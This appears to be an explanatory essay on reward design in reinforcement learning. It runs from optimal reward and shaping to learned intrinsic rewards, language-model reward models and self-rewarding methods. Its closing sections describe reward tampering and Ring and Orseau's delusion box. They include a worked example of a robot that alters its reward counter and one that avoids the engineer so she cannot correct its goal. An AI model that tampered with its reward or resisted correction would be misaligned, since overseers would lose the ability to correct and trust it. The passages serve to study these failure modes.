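The can-collecting robot shows how the best reward to give an agent can differ from the designer's own measure of success. At a discount rate of 0.5, the robot waits forever once its battery is low, and averages 1 per step by the engineer's count of cans and rescues. If the engineer adds a bonus of 1 for recharging, recharging is worth about 2.9 and waiting 2.5, so the robot goes home, recharges and searches again. It then averages about 1.67 per step by the engineer's original count, which leaves out the bonus. A robot with a discount rate of 0.9 recharges even without the bonus, so adding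 it doesn't raise that robot's average.

The textbook counts reward as part of the problem and not of the method. Here the designer's objective defines the problem, and the agent's reward becomes one more setting of the method, alongside the learning rate. This seems to me the most important consequence of the optimal reward problem for the debate over internal and external reward. The textbook's argument for placing reward outside the agent applies to the designer's objective, but much less clearly to the signal that the agent learns from. (The argument from control still applies to that signal.)

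Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. The recharging bonus and the thirst penalty both break this rule. Singh and colleagues still consider it good advice for people who write rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the real goal. Their own reward functions avoided this problem because a search had tested each one against fitness.

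### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues argue that a separate reward helps because real agents are bounded, with limited time, memory or computing power. To make this precise, they define six agents that differ in whether they learn from the designer's own objective or the best separate reward, and in their other settings, such as how far ahead they plan.

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings without any limits |
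|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective as reward | A | B | C |
| Best separate reward | D | E | F |

All six are judged by the designer's objective. Moving right or down in the table never makes an agent worse, because each move gives the designer more to choose from. The paper's main claim is that E often beats B, which would mean that a separate reward makes up for some of what the agent lacks. Finding B and E exactly is intractable, so the experiments compare A with D, which leaves open whether an engineer could sometimes have done as well by keeping the original reward and choosing better settings.

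The clearest evidence comes from a version of Foraging in which the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, all the bird's plans look equally good and it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward at each planning depth from 0 to 9. The choice of reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird didn't plan at all, or from depth 8, where it could plan far enough ahead to reach any worm. At the depths in between, a separate reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead with the designer's reward.

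Sorg and colleagues also compared the bird that can't see worms with an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked. The agent with this memory ate 0.1153 worms per step. The bird without it ate 0.0745 with the best reward and almost none with the designer's reward, so the best reward closed most of the gap.

They conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate reward. (The paper prints this as a claim about E and F, but its reasoning fits C and F.) Sorg later states it as a fact, and it is hard to see how it could be false. Agent C already responds to histories in the best possible way, as measured by the designer's objective, so changing the reward cannot improve on it.

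Economists have applied similar reasoning to people. As Singh and colleagues report, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued in 2006 that an agent who fully understood how the world works would do best by trying to maximise its descendants. They argued that creatures with less understanding do better if they value eating and sex for their own sake. Sorg gives their example of people who remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. The fear is useful because people aren't very good at telling snakes apart, and learning from experience which ones are venomous can be fatal.

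### A reward that contradicts the designer

Sorg's dissertation describes an experiment in which the best reward reverses the designer's preferences. An agent moves around a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values each worm the agent eats at 0.04 and each fish at 1. Worms are easy to get, since the agent only has to find them and stay there. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it and use it as bait.

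Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward function at each length. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to make the learning worthwhile. The best reward function in this range strongly rewards eating worms and strongly penalizes eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward function strongly rewards eating fish and strongly penalizes eating worms, and this penalty keeps the agent from eating the worms it needs as bait.

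Agents that learned from the designer's own values took up fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had let those values shift up or down by a constant to help the agents explore. The best reward function also depended on the agent's exploration rate. An agent that acts at random more often is more likely to eat its bait by accident, so it needs a longer lifetime before fishing is worthwhile.

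So a designer with fixed preferences should give different rewards to agents that differ only in how long they will run or how often they explore. An observer who knew only the agent's reward would sometimes be wrong about what the designer wanted.

### Potential-based shaping

An older way to help an agent with extra reward is called shaping, a term engineers borrowed from animal training. Shaping can go wrong, as in a program by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) that Sorg describes. The program learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and received a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Without a matching penalty for travelling the wrong way, it rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly.

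Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a solution in 1999. They assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $H$ steps, nearly all of these extra terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

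The total bonus depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a circle gets a total bonus of zero. With discounting and no time limit, the first term on the right goes to zero and the second is the same for every policy, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

This guarantee also limits the method. Suppose the engineer tries to fix the short-sighted can-collecting robot by shaping, with a potential of 2 for a high battery and 0 for a low one. Recharging then earns a bonus of $0.5 \times 2 - 0 = 1$, as before. But the robot now loses 1 on every search that leaves the battery high and 2 on every search that drains it. Recharging is still worth about 1.8 and waiting 2.0, so the robot keeps waiting. No choice of potential would change this, because waiting is the best policy for a robot with that discount rate.

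Shaping can still speed up learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for Q-learning and similar algorithms, shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which it gradually replaces as it learns from experience. Singh and colleagues point out that in the childhood version of Boxes, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food. In Foraging, the bird needs to explore for its whole life, and a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can't make it keep exploring.

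Sorg also proves that shaping covers only some of the changes a designer could make to a reward. If two routes of equal length connect the same two states and the designer gives no reward on either, shaping adds the same total to both because they start and end in the same places. A general reward function can favour one of them. A shaping reward may still be the best solution to some problems, but a designer who considers only shaping rewards will miss better ones for some agents.

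### Limits of the experiments

Singh and colleagues chose what the reward functions could depend on. In Boxes, they included the state of the boxes so that a reward function could encourage playing with them. In Foraging, they included recency because they expected a bird with a poor memory to need it. The outer search then set the numbers in the reward functions. So the experiments show that a search will use such features when they are available, but not that it would have produced curiosity without them.

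The worlds are also tiny, and at least one was tuned. Singh and colleagues used experiments to choose the 10% chance of a box closing, so that running between the boxes would be better than waiting at one. This is fine for a demonstration, but we can't infer from these results how often a separate reward would help elsewhere. Sorg and colleagues tested one task that they hadn't built, in which a two-part robot arm has to swing its tip above a line. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

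Another of their results suggests that a good reward can work in more than one world. In a world called Dark Room, the agent's location sensor can't distinguish two dark squares. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering the dark and coming back out on the same side, and ate only 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward punished it for visiting places where its predictions were poor, a motivation that Sorg compares to anxiety. With that reward, the agent took the longer route and ate 0.0895 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues ran the same search in a second world, where a giant fan blows the agent away from its food, and then rounded off the numbers from both searches to make a single reward function. It did well in both worlds, though the two grids differ only slightly.

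The amount of computation the search needs is a more serious obstacle. If each of the 54,000 reward functions in the childhood version of Boxes had 200 lifetimes of 20,000 steps, the search took 216 billion steps of simulation, and Singh and colleagues repeated the trials with a range of learning and exploration rates. All this produced a reward function for a world of only 36 squares and two boxes. Evolution can search this way because huge numbers of lifetimes happen in parallel, but the builder of a real robot can't.

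Smarter search methods reduce the computation needed to find a good reward function. Niekum searched for reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty with genetic programming, which breeds small programs and keeps the best. The programs weren't restricted to a fixed list of values, and the best of them beat the best of the original 3,240 reward functions. Adding irrelevant inputs slowed the search only a little. However, this was an early result from the same small grid. Sorg's dissertation instead uses a gradient method that improves the reward function while the agent is running.

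Finally, in all of these experiments, a person chose the fitness function by deciding that meals, worms or fish were what counted. The outer search explains where a reward function could come from, given a measure of success. In nature, nobody has to choose that measure, because animals that leave more offspring become more common. A machine's designer chooses its measure, which matters for whether a machine with its own reward could also have its own ends.

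### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only by degree

Singh and colleagues conclude from the experiments that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is one of degree. A single search produced rewards for eating and for opening boxes, and selected both because they led to more fitness. On their view, we call a reward extrinsic when the rewarded activity contributes to fitness fairly directly, and intrinsic when the connection is more remote. Strictly speaking, the connection is always indirect. Even sex only predicts passing on one's genes, though it does so better than childhood play. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, add that the complexity of the connection also matters.

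The experiments support part of this conclusion. If one process can produce both kinds of reward, we can't tell them apart by whether evolution, or a search that imitates it, produced them.

I find a scale of directness less convincing. None of these papers offers a way to measure directness, and the labels in the 2009 paper don't seem to follow it. Singh and colleagues present the reward for water in Hungry-Thirsty as extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes as intrinsic. Neither activity adds to fitness, and the agent has to do each before it can eat. Opening a box comes exactly one step before a meal, but after drinking, the agent still has to walk to the food. Judged by directness, opening a box should therefore be more extrinsic than drinking. It probably seems intrinsic because it reminds us of a child playing with a box.

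Oudeyer and Kaplan's test classifies the cases differently. It counts a reward as intrinsic if the reward depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever they are about. The recency bonus in Foraging qualifies because it compares only times and would work in any world, but the reward for half-open boxes does not, because it is specific to boxes. The test concerns the information a reward uses, and the experiments concern the reward's origin, so both could be right. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards could come from the same process and still differ sharply in the information they use.

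## Machines that learn or compute their own reward

The gradient method in Sorg's dissertation avoids an exhaustive search by adjusting the reward function a little at a time. Other researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks. Some language models now learn from rewards that depend only on their own answers.

### Two updates in turn

The method needs two sets of adjustable numbers. The policy's parameters, $\theta$, determine how likely the agent is to take each action. The reward function's parameters, $\eta$, determine how much reward each action or situation earns. One round goes as follows:

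1. The agent acts, and the critic rewards it according to $\eta$.
2. The learning algorithm changes $\theta$ so that the agent gets more of that reward.
3. The program works out how a slightly different $\eta$ would have changed step 2, and how much the designer's objective would have gained or lost as a result.
4. It moves $\eta$ in the direction that raises the designer's objective.

Step 3 uses the chain rule from calculus. If $J^{ex}$ is the expected total of the designer's objective and $\theta'$ is the policy after step 2, then

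$$\frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J^{ex}}{\partial \theta'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}$$

The first factor is how much the designer gains from a small change in the policy, and the second is how much a small change in the reward alters the policy.

Suppose the can-collecting robot must choose between a left and a right corridor, and only the right one has cans. It goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5 at the start. The engineer scores 1 for going right and 0 for going left, but the robot's critic starts out badly, with a reward of −1 for going right and 0 for going left. With a step size of 1 for the policy and 10 for the reward, the first five rounds go like this:

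| After round | Chance of going right | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.03 |

The robot gets worse for two rounds because it is learning from a bad reward. The reward improves during those rounds, and from the third round the policy improves too. If the engineer had scored the left corridor instead, the same procedure would have lowered the reward for going right even further.

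### A planner that adjusts its reward

Sorg's algorithm, called policy gradient for reward design, is for agents that plan with a model of their world. Planning turns a reward function into behaviour, so Sorg treats the reward's parameters as if they were parameters of the policy. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead, gives each action a score $Q(a)$ for the reward it expects, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\tau Q(a)}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly it favours the best one. This makes behaviour change smoothly with the reward. After each step, the reward's parameters $\beta$ change by

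$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha\, r\, z$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $r$ is the designer's reward for that step, and $z$ is a fading record of which changes to $\beta$ would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. When the bird in the Foraging world eats a worm, $r$ is 1, and the update adjusts the bird's own reward to favour whatever it has just been doing. On every other step $r$ is 0 and the reward function stays as it is.

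Sorg tested this in a version of Foraging where the bird can see the worm, one move in ten goes astray, and a bird that plans seven steps ahead doesn't need to adjust its reward. One reward function was a table of 324 numbers, one for each combination of observation and action. Another had four features, including how long ago the bird last visited a place. Over 5,000 steps, birds that planned fewer than seven steps ahead ate more worms if they adjusted their reward than if they kept the designer's. With the table, they all approached the best possible rate. Birds that planned four to six steps ahead got close to that rate sooner with the four features, but birds with shorter plans never reached it that way.

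In another test, the bird's model of the world left out the walls between the corridors. Learning then took more than ten times as long, and the birds that planned furthest ahead learned most slowly, presumably because they relied most on the inaccurate model. Even so, every bird with the full table eventually reached the best rate, because its reward function had come to compensate for the missing walls.

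If the agent in this method plans only one step ahead, an action's score is its reward, so the learned reward function is a list of preferences among actions. Sorg points out that the algorithm then reduces to an older method for learning policies. The same number can therefore be a reward or part of a policy, depending on whether the rest of the agent plans or learns from it. In a one-step planner, the reward function makes up most of the part that chooses actions.

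### Learned bonuses for games and simulated bodies

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly. Their agent learned from the sum of the designer's reward and a bonus that a neural network computed from what the agent observed and did. Training adjusted the policy to increase this sum and the network to increase the designer's reward alone. In principle, each update of the network requires fresh experience with the new policy. They instead reused the old experience, weighting each action by how likely the new policy was to take it relative to the old one.

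The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari video games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. The agent with the learned bonus scored higher than the agent without it on all 15, and by more than ten per cent on nine. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage a little, because the researchers reported the best result for each game from a search over two extra settings, with six values of one and four of the other, while the plain agent kept its standard settings. A much simpler bonus, a small constant reward for staying alive, produced higher scores than the learned one on two games.

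A second experiment had no such tuning for each task. Five simulated bodies had to learn to move, and they received the designer's reward only as a lump sum every 20 steps. The learned bonus helped four of them and hurt the fifth, Ant.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the policy only on the network's reward, while the network still learned from the designer's reward. Three of the five bodies did about as well as with the mixture, one did worse and one did better. So a policy can learn to walk without receiving the reward that defines the task, provided that this reward trains the network that computes the policy's reward.

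### Reward functions with a memory

In the 2018 experiments, the policy and the reward function were learned together in a single lifetime. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returned to the many lifetimes of the optimal reward problem, in which only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. The policy learned from this reward alone. The reward function was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory, and its input was the whole history of the lifetime so far, including the designer's rewards.

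In a small world called Random ABC, the agent can walk to one of three objects in each episode. The designer's reward is between −1 and 1 for object A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. These values differ between lifetimes but stay fixed across the episodes within each one. The learned reward function penalized going to B from the start. It rewarded the agent for trying A and C in the first episodes, and afterwards for returning to whichever had the higher reward. For example, it rewarded returning to A in a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1.

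Another world, Key-Box, requires the agent to fetch a key before it can open any of three boxes. The key has no value to the designer, and agents trained on the designer's reward never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as a hand-designed strategy. In a third world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current favourite, which made its behaviour more random and helped it adapt to the change.

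Singh and colleagues had predicted that the reward function would capture what is true in every environment and the value function what is true in the present one. These results complicate that prediction. In Random ABC, "try both, then keep to the better one" applies in every lifetime, but "A is better" is true only in some. A reward function that takes the lifetime's history as input can capture both. The memory mattered, because the restricted version that received only the current step did much worse.

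Zheng and colleagues also changed the learner. They reversed the meaning of the movement commands, added diagonal moves, or replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning, and the learned reward was still useful in each case. A rival method, RL², carries a whole trained policy from one lifetime to the next. It did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, because its agent could already walk to the objects at the start of a lifetime. It did poorly once the commands were reversed, because its policy relied on what each command used to do. A reward for reaching A still applies after such a change.

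### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used evolution instead of a gradient for the outer search in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes, and the team that captures more flags wins. The designers wanted agents that win, but a win or loss after 4,500 actions gives little information about which actions were good, and an agent that learned from results alone learned nothing.

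Each agent therefore had its own table of 13 rewards, one for each kind of scoring event, such as picking up a flag or being tagged by an opponent. Two processes ran together:

- In the inner process, each agent learned by RL to collect as much of its own reward as possible.
- In the outer process, the program compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. It gave the weaker agent a copy of the stronger one's policy, rewards and learning settings, and then raised or lowered each copied reward by 20% with a probability of 5%.

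The designers had also chosen whether the reward for each event started out positive or negative. Capturing a flag started out positive, for example, and being tagged started out negative. The starting size was random, between 0.1 and 10. Changing a number by 20% never changes its sign, so evolution could adjust only the size of each reward.

One comparison isolates the effect of the evolved rewards. The team tested agents on a version of the game without opponents, which they hadn't trained on. Agents trained on Quake's standard points, such as 6 for a capture and 1 for picking up a flag, scored an average of 14 flags per match. Agents with the same design and evolved rewards scored 23. A more elaborate memory raised the average to 37. In the real game, the final agents beat strong human players. Fast reactions explain only part of this, because strong players still won just 21% of games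 when the agents saw everything about a quarter of a second late (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*).

The 2019 article also says that the agents learn from a single signal per match, whether their team won. That describes the outer process well, but the inner process also used the 13 scoring events and the designers' opinion of which were good. People can also set the reward sizes by hand. Mathewson describes how OpenAI's team did so for the game Dota 2, and found that an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly.

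### Language models and people's judgements

A language model writes an answer by choosing one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. When developers train the model by RL, each choice is an action, and the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. Something has to score the answer, but it is often hard to write down what makes an answer good.

One solution is a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the network until its scores fit the comparisons. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

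$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the network gives $A$ a score of 2 and $B$ a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose $A$ 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the comparisons equally well. The network then scores answers that no person has read, and the language model learns from those scores.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, count this as internal reward. They borrow the two-panel diagram of Barto, Singh and Chentanez and put the reward model in the internal environment, because it interprets outside signals before the RL agent receives any reward. They compare this to the way a child may mistake praise for criticism. But people's comparisons still determine which scores count as right, so the reward originates outside even though it is computed internally.

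They also identify a problem with training a policy and its reward model at the same time. A poor reward model sends the policy noisy rewards, and a poor policy collects poor data for the reward model. One of their examples is a program that recognises a handwritten digit by moving a small window over a cluttered image. The window's policy receives the reward

$$r = \log q(y) - \log p(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct digit after seeing what the window found, and $p(y)$ is the probability before looking. With ten equally likely digits, $p(y)$ is 0.1. Suppose the window has found enough for an ideal classifier to give the correct digit a probability of 0.5, which would earn a reward of 1.6. A half-trained classifier might give it 0.01, and the reward would be −2.3. The policy would then learn to avoid a place that was worth looking at.

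Li and colleagues confirmed that the noise does harm. When they rewarded the policy using a classifier they had already trained, the policy learned faster and became more accurate. A real project doesn't start with a trained classifier, so they suggest replacing the logarithm with a clipped linear function, because the logarithm exaggerates errors when $q(y)$ is close to zero.

### Answer checkers

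For some questions, a program can check the answer without predicting anyone's opinion. It can compare the final line of a mathematical solution with a stored answer, or run code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The language model can't change the stored answer, so this arrangement closely fits the textbook view that reward is external to the agent.

The checker still contains human decisions, though they are easy to overlook. Mathewson gives the example of Go, where the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Players don't always agree on when a game is over or who has won, so the programmers had to adopt a set of rules that a computer can apply. Similarly, someone has to supply the answers for a mathematics checker and decide whether "0.5" and "1/2" count as the same.

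### Rewarding agreement

When the correct answers are unavailable, a program can have the model answer the same question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains models this way on test questions without using the answer key, and reports large gains in mathematics.

The danger is easiest to see with a single question. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model gives it 30% of the time. It says 15 in 60% of its attempts and something else in the remaining 10%. With enough attempts, 15 always wins the vote. Let each round of training double the weight of the rewarded answer and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table compares this with a checker that rewards 12:

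| After round | Correct, trained on the vote | Share of answers rewarded by the vote | Correct, trained on the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 19% | 75% | 46% |
| 2 | 11% | 86% | 63% |
| 3 | 6% | 92% | 77% |

When an error wins the vote, it earns the reward, which makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote. An engineer who watched only the reward would mistake this for steady progress.

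Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a larger vote only picks the model's most frequent answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model has two possible answers and gives the correct one 40% of the time, a vote among five attempts picks the correct answer about 32% of the time, and a vote among 25 picks it about 15% of the time.

Training on votes can still raise a model's overall score. Take a test of ten questions. On seven of them the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and on the other three it behaves as in the table. Its accuracy starts at 51%. If training makes the most common answer to each question certain, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model now gets three questions wrong every time. So the method should help when a model is usually right already, and do harm on exactly the questions where it most needs correcting. (This assumes that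 practice on one question doesn't affect the others, which isn't true of a real model and may work in either direction.)

In practice, one network answers every question, so a model that answered "0" to everything would agree with itself every time and earn the full reward on the whole test. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar failure. Training on agreement at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but the reward later came to favour answers that were confident and wrong.

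### Rewarding confidence

Another approach needs no vote. At each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program can measure how far these probabilities are from being all equal. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is a measure of this kind, averaged over the answer:

$$c = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log(V p_j)$$

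Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so confidence can be a useful reward only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

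Intuitor's developers found that it worked as well as training with correct answers on mathematics problems. *No Free Lunch: Rethinking Internal Feedback for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested several measures of confidence and found that performance also improved early on, but fell below its starting level with longer training. Models that had already been trained to follow instructions gained little. Both findings make sense if confidence is informative at first and training then raises it on wrong answers as well as right ones.

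Using confidence as the reward also fits poorly with the textbook's notation, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, in which the reward depends only on the state and the action. Under Intuitor, the same answer to the same question earns a different reward later in training, because the model's probabilities have changed. The notation would fit only if we counted the model's parameters as part of the environment's state. Votes have the same problem, since the reward for answering 15 depends on how often the model answers 15.

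### What still comes from outside

The table answers the questions of physical location, inputs and origin for each system.

| System | Where the reward is computed | Inputs | What fixed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorg's planning bird | In the bird's own program | What the bird observes and does, and sometimes when it last did so | A gradient on worms eaten |
| Agents with a learned bonus (2018) | In a network beside the policy | Observations and actions | A gradient on the designer's reward |
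| Agents with a remembering reward (2019) | In a network beside the policy | The whole lifetime, including the designer's rewards | A gradient on the designer's reward over many lifetimes |
| Capture the Flag agents | In each agent's table | 13 scoring events | Evolution, by wins, from signs that people chose |
| Language model with a reward model | In a second network | The question and the answer | People's comparisons |
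| Language model with a checker | In a separate program | The answer and a stored solution or tests | Whoever wrote the solutions or tests |
| Language model that votes | In the training program | The model's own answers | Researchers |
| Language model rewarded for confidence | In the training program, from the model's probabilities | The model's own probabilities | Researchers |

These systems barely differ in where the reward is formally located. Zheng and colleagues drew their 2018 reward network inside the agent, but the policy had no action that rewrote it, so under the textbook definition it would belong to the environment. The policy can't rewrite the rules for votes and confidence either. The systems differ in how easily the policy can control the inputs to the reward. A Capture the Flag agent has to reach the other team's base to earn its reward for a capture. A model that learns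 from votes can earn reward just by giving consistent answers, which is close to Legg and Hutter's example of an environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward.

Mathewson argues that rewards come from humans and will continue to, even when a program learns them, because people decide what counts as good behaviour. The first six rows support this, since people supplied the standard in each. The last two have no outside objective during training and come closest to a machine that rewards itself. But researchers still wrote the rule that agreement or confidence is good, chose the questions, and started from a model that had learned from human writing. That earlier learning is presumably why the model's most common answer is so often right. Researchers also need some questions with known answers if they want to stop training before performance falls.

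The absence of an outside objective doesn't by itself explain the collapse. In the 2019 experiments, nothing corrected the reward function during a new agent's lifetime either, and it still led the agent to the right object. But training had already tested that function over entire lifetimes, and gradient updates had removed whatever failed late in them. A researcher could test a voting rule the same way, by running many long trainings and keeping only the versions that still raised accuracy at the end, but would need the correct answers to measure accuracy.

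## Receiving a reward signal and having a goal

Sutton and Barto say that the reward signal defines an agent's goal, but reward can relate to an agent's goal in at least three ways. The agent may aim at the signal itself and do whatever yields the highest values. It may have its own reward function and use it to score the futures it could bring about, whether or not any signal arrives. Or the signal may only have shaped the agent's policy during training, and the resulting policy may have a different goal or none.

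These agents can behave identically as long as the signal reflects what the designer wanted. They are easier to tell apart when they can change the signal.

### A robot that can alter its counter

Suppose the can-collecting robot's critic reads a counter on the bin, and the reward is the number on the counter. At each step, the robot can either collect a can, which makes the counter read 1, or alter the counter to read 10 and collect nothing. The totals in the table use $\gamma = 0.9$, as before.

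| Robot | What it adds up | Always collecting | Always altering | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the signal | Rewards it will receive | 10 | 100 | Alters the counter |
| Scores futures at 1 per can | Cans it will collect | 10 | 0 | Collects cans |
| Scores futures at 1 per unit on the counter | Readings it will see | 10 | 100 | Alters the counter |
| Learned to collect cans in training and never tried the counter | Nothing | – | – | Collects cans |

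The two robots that score futures differ only in their reward functions. The last robot does not compare totals. It goes to the nearest can because training made it likely to do so.

### Agents that aim at the signal

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what very intelligent agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They gave several idealised agents that no real computer could run a "delusion box", which can change an agent's observations before they reach it. Their RL agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it sets the box to send a reward of 1 at every step.

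The agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and ignoring it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent will use the box by the time

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If we rescale the robot's readings so that 10 becomes 1, collecting cans earns 0.1 per step. The robot will then alter its counter by the time it is about 53% sure that it is able to.

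Ring and Orseau also considered an agent with no reward signal, whose goal is written into its own utility function. It uses the box too, because its utility function is computed only from its observations, and producing the right observations with the box can be quicker than achieving the goal. Scoring observations in place of the goal is the same mistake as scoring futures by the counter, so putting the goal inside the agent doesn't by itself stop the agent from faking its observations. An agent that aims to predict its inputs correctly also uses the box, to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from inputs that it wrote itself.

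Ring and Orseau compare the RL agent's use of the box to human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason and observe the rest of the world, since it only has to replace its reward. The agent with a built-in goal has to replace its observations and so blinds itself. This difference matters if the environment can change the agents' code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best RL agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because only a change to its code could end its supply of maximum reward. These arguments about ideal agents are informal, and Ring and Orseau don't present most of them as theorems. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to find the box.

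### Agents that judge futures by the rule they have now

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected that RL can only define agents that aim to maximise expected reward in the real world, which isn't what people want from them. He proposed instead giving the agent a utility function and having it choose the actions with the highest expected utility.

Such an agent differs from one that maximises reward but computes the reward itself. The robot that scores futures at 1 per can gives a score of 0 to a future with an altered counter and no cans, even though it would receive readings of 10 in that future. An ordinary planning agent uses its copy of the reward rule only to predict what the critic will send, and should correct the copy if the critic changes. Dewey's kind of agent uses its function as the standard for judging futures, so no reading from the critic could show the function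 to be mistaken.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference as a change of one subscript. Let $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ be the reward for state $S_t$ under the reward function in force at time $t$, which may change along the way. An ordinary RL agent and a "current-reward-function" agent, both deciding at time $k$, maximise respectively

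$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The ordinary agent can raise its total reward by changing future reward functions. The other agent scores every future state with the reward function it has at time $k$, so a later function that gives higher rewards would not raise its total. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward functions.

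Scoring possible futures with the robot's present reward function solves only part of the problem. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with the information it receives, and they propose separate remedies. If the reward function reads the counter, altering the counter is tampering with information. So the robot also needs a reward function that scores cans.

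An agent that judges futures by its present function may also resist having that function corrected. Suppose the engineer is on her way to change the robot's rule so that it collects bottles instead of cans. If the robot collects a can now and lets her make the change, it will collect only bottles afterwards, for a total value of 1 by its present rule. If it spends this step avoiding her, it can then collect cans indefinitely, for a total value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so it will avoid her.

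This calculation depends on the robot predicting that a new rule will change its behaviour. An agent can instead plan as if it would always act on its present rule, even though it won't. To a robot that plans this way, letting the engineer change the rule seems worth 10 and avoiding her seems worth 9, so it keeps collecting and she changes the rule.

Everitt and colleagues found the same contrast in a small grid world, where the intended task is to gather diamonds but the agent's starting reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it itself. The best ordinary RL agent makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that accounts for the effect of a new reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores this effect leaves the function alone, doesn't avoid the user, and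 eventually gathers diamonds.

These results assume, among other things, that nobody else can see the agent's reward function. If others could see it, the agent might have a reason to change the function to convince them that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues think the best design depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

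### Preferences without a reward signal

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, removes the reward signal. An active inference agent's preferences are part of its probabilistic model of the world. The agent gives high probability to the observations it prefers, as a fish might "expect" to be in water, and acts to bring them about.

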